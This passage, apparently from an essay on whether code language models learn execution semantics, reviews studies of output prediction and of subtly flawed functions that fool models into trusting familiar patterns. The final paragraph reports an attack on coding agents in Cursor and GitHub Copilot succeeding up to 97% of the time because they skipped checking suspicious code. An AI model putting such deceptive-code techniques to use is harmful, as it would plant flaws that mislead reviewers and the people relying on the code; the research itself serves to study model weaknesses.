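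There is good evidence for part of this. In Le and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V3 correctly predicted 99.3% of the competition programs' outputs with the original names and 98.6% with placeholders. The researchers had selected programs with many branches, and on new inputs the model never repeated an old output. Names and stored answers cannot easily explain this result. A template could explain more of it, because a model that knows what an algorithm is for can sometimes work out the answer without checking the code.

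The altered functions also don't represent how models typically handle small changes, because Bernstein and colleagues kept only those that worked. Even if the 81 and 88 working flaws came from the same 1,000 attempts, more than four-fifths of the attempts failed. Some failed for technical reasons, such as an edit that didn't change the output, but others presumably failed because the model noticed the change.

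The strongest evidence for learned semantics comes from reasoning models, which detected most of the flaws that the three older models had missed. To reject the familiar answer, a model has to detect that the code does something else, so the newer models must have applied at least some of the language's rules to the code they were given. Applying those rules is a form of execution semantics, whether or not the model writes out the steps.

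This doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the improvement, because the newer models also differ in their training and probably in size, and the older models could write out their reasoning too. Comparing one model with extended reasoning on and off would be more informative. Even with the improvement, flaws made with o3 still fooled reasoning models most of the time.

The distinction between ability and habit matters in practice for coding agents. Bernstein and colleagues tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both running GPT-5, on 50 popular software projects and report that their attack succeeded up to 97% of the time. The agents could have run the suspicious function and seen the result, but according to the researchers, they were too confident in the familiar pattern to check. A programmer with the same habit might well understand the language but would still be a poor choice to review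 code from an untrusted source.
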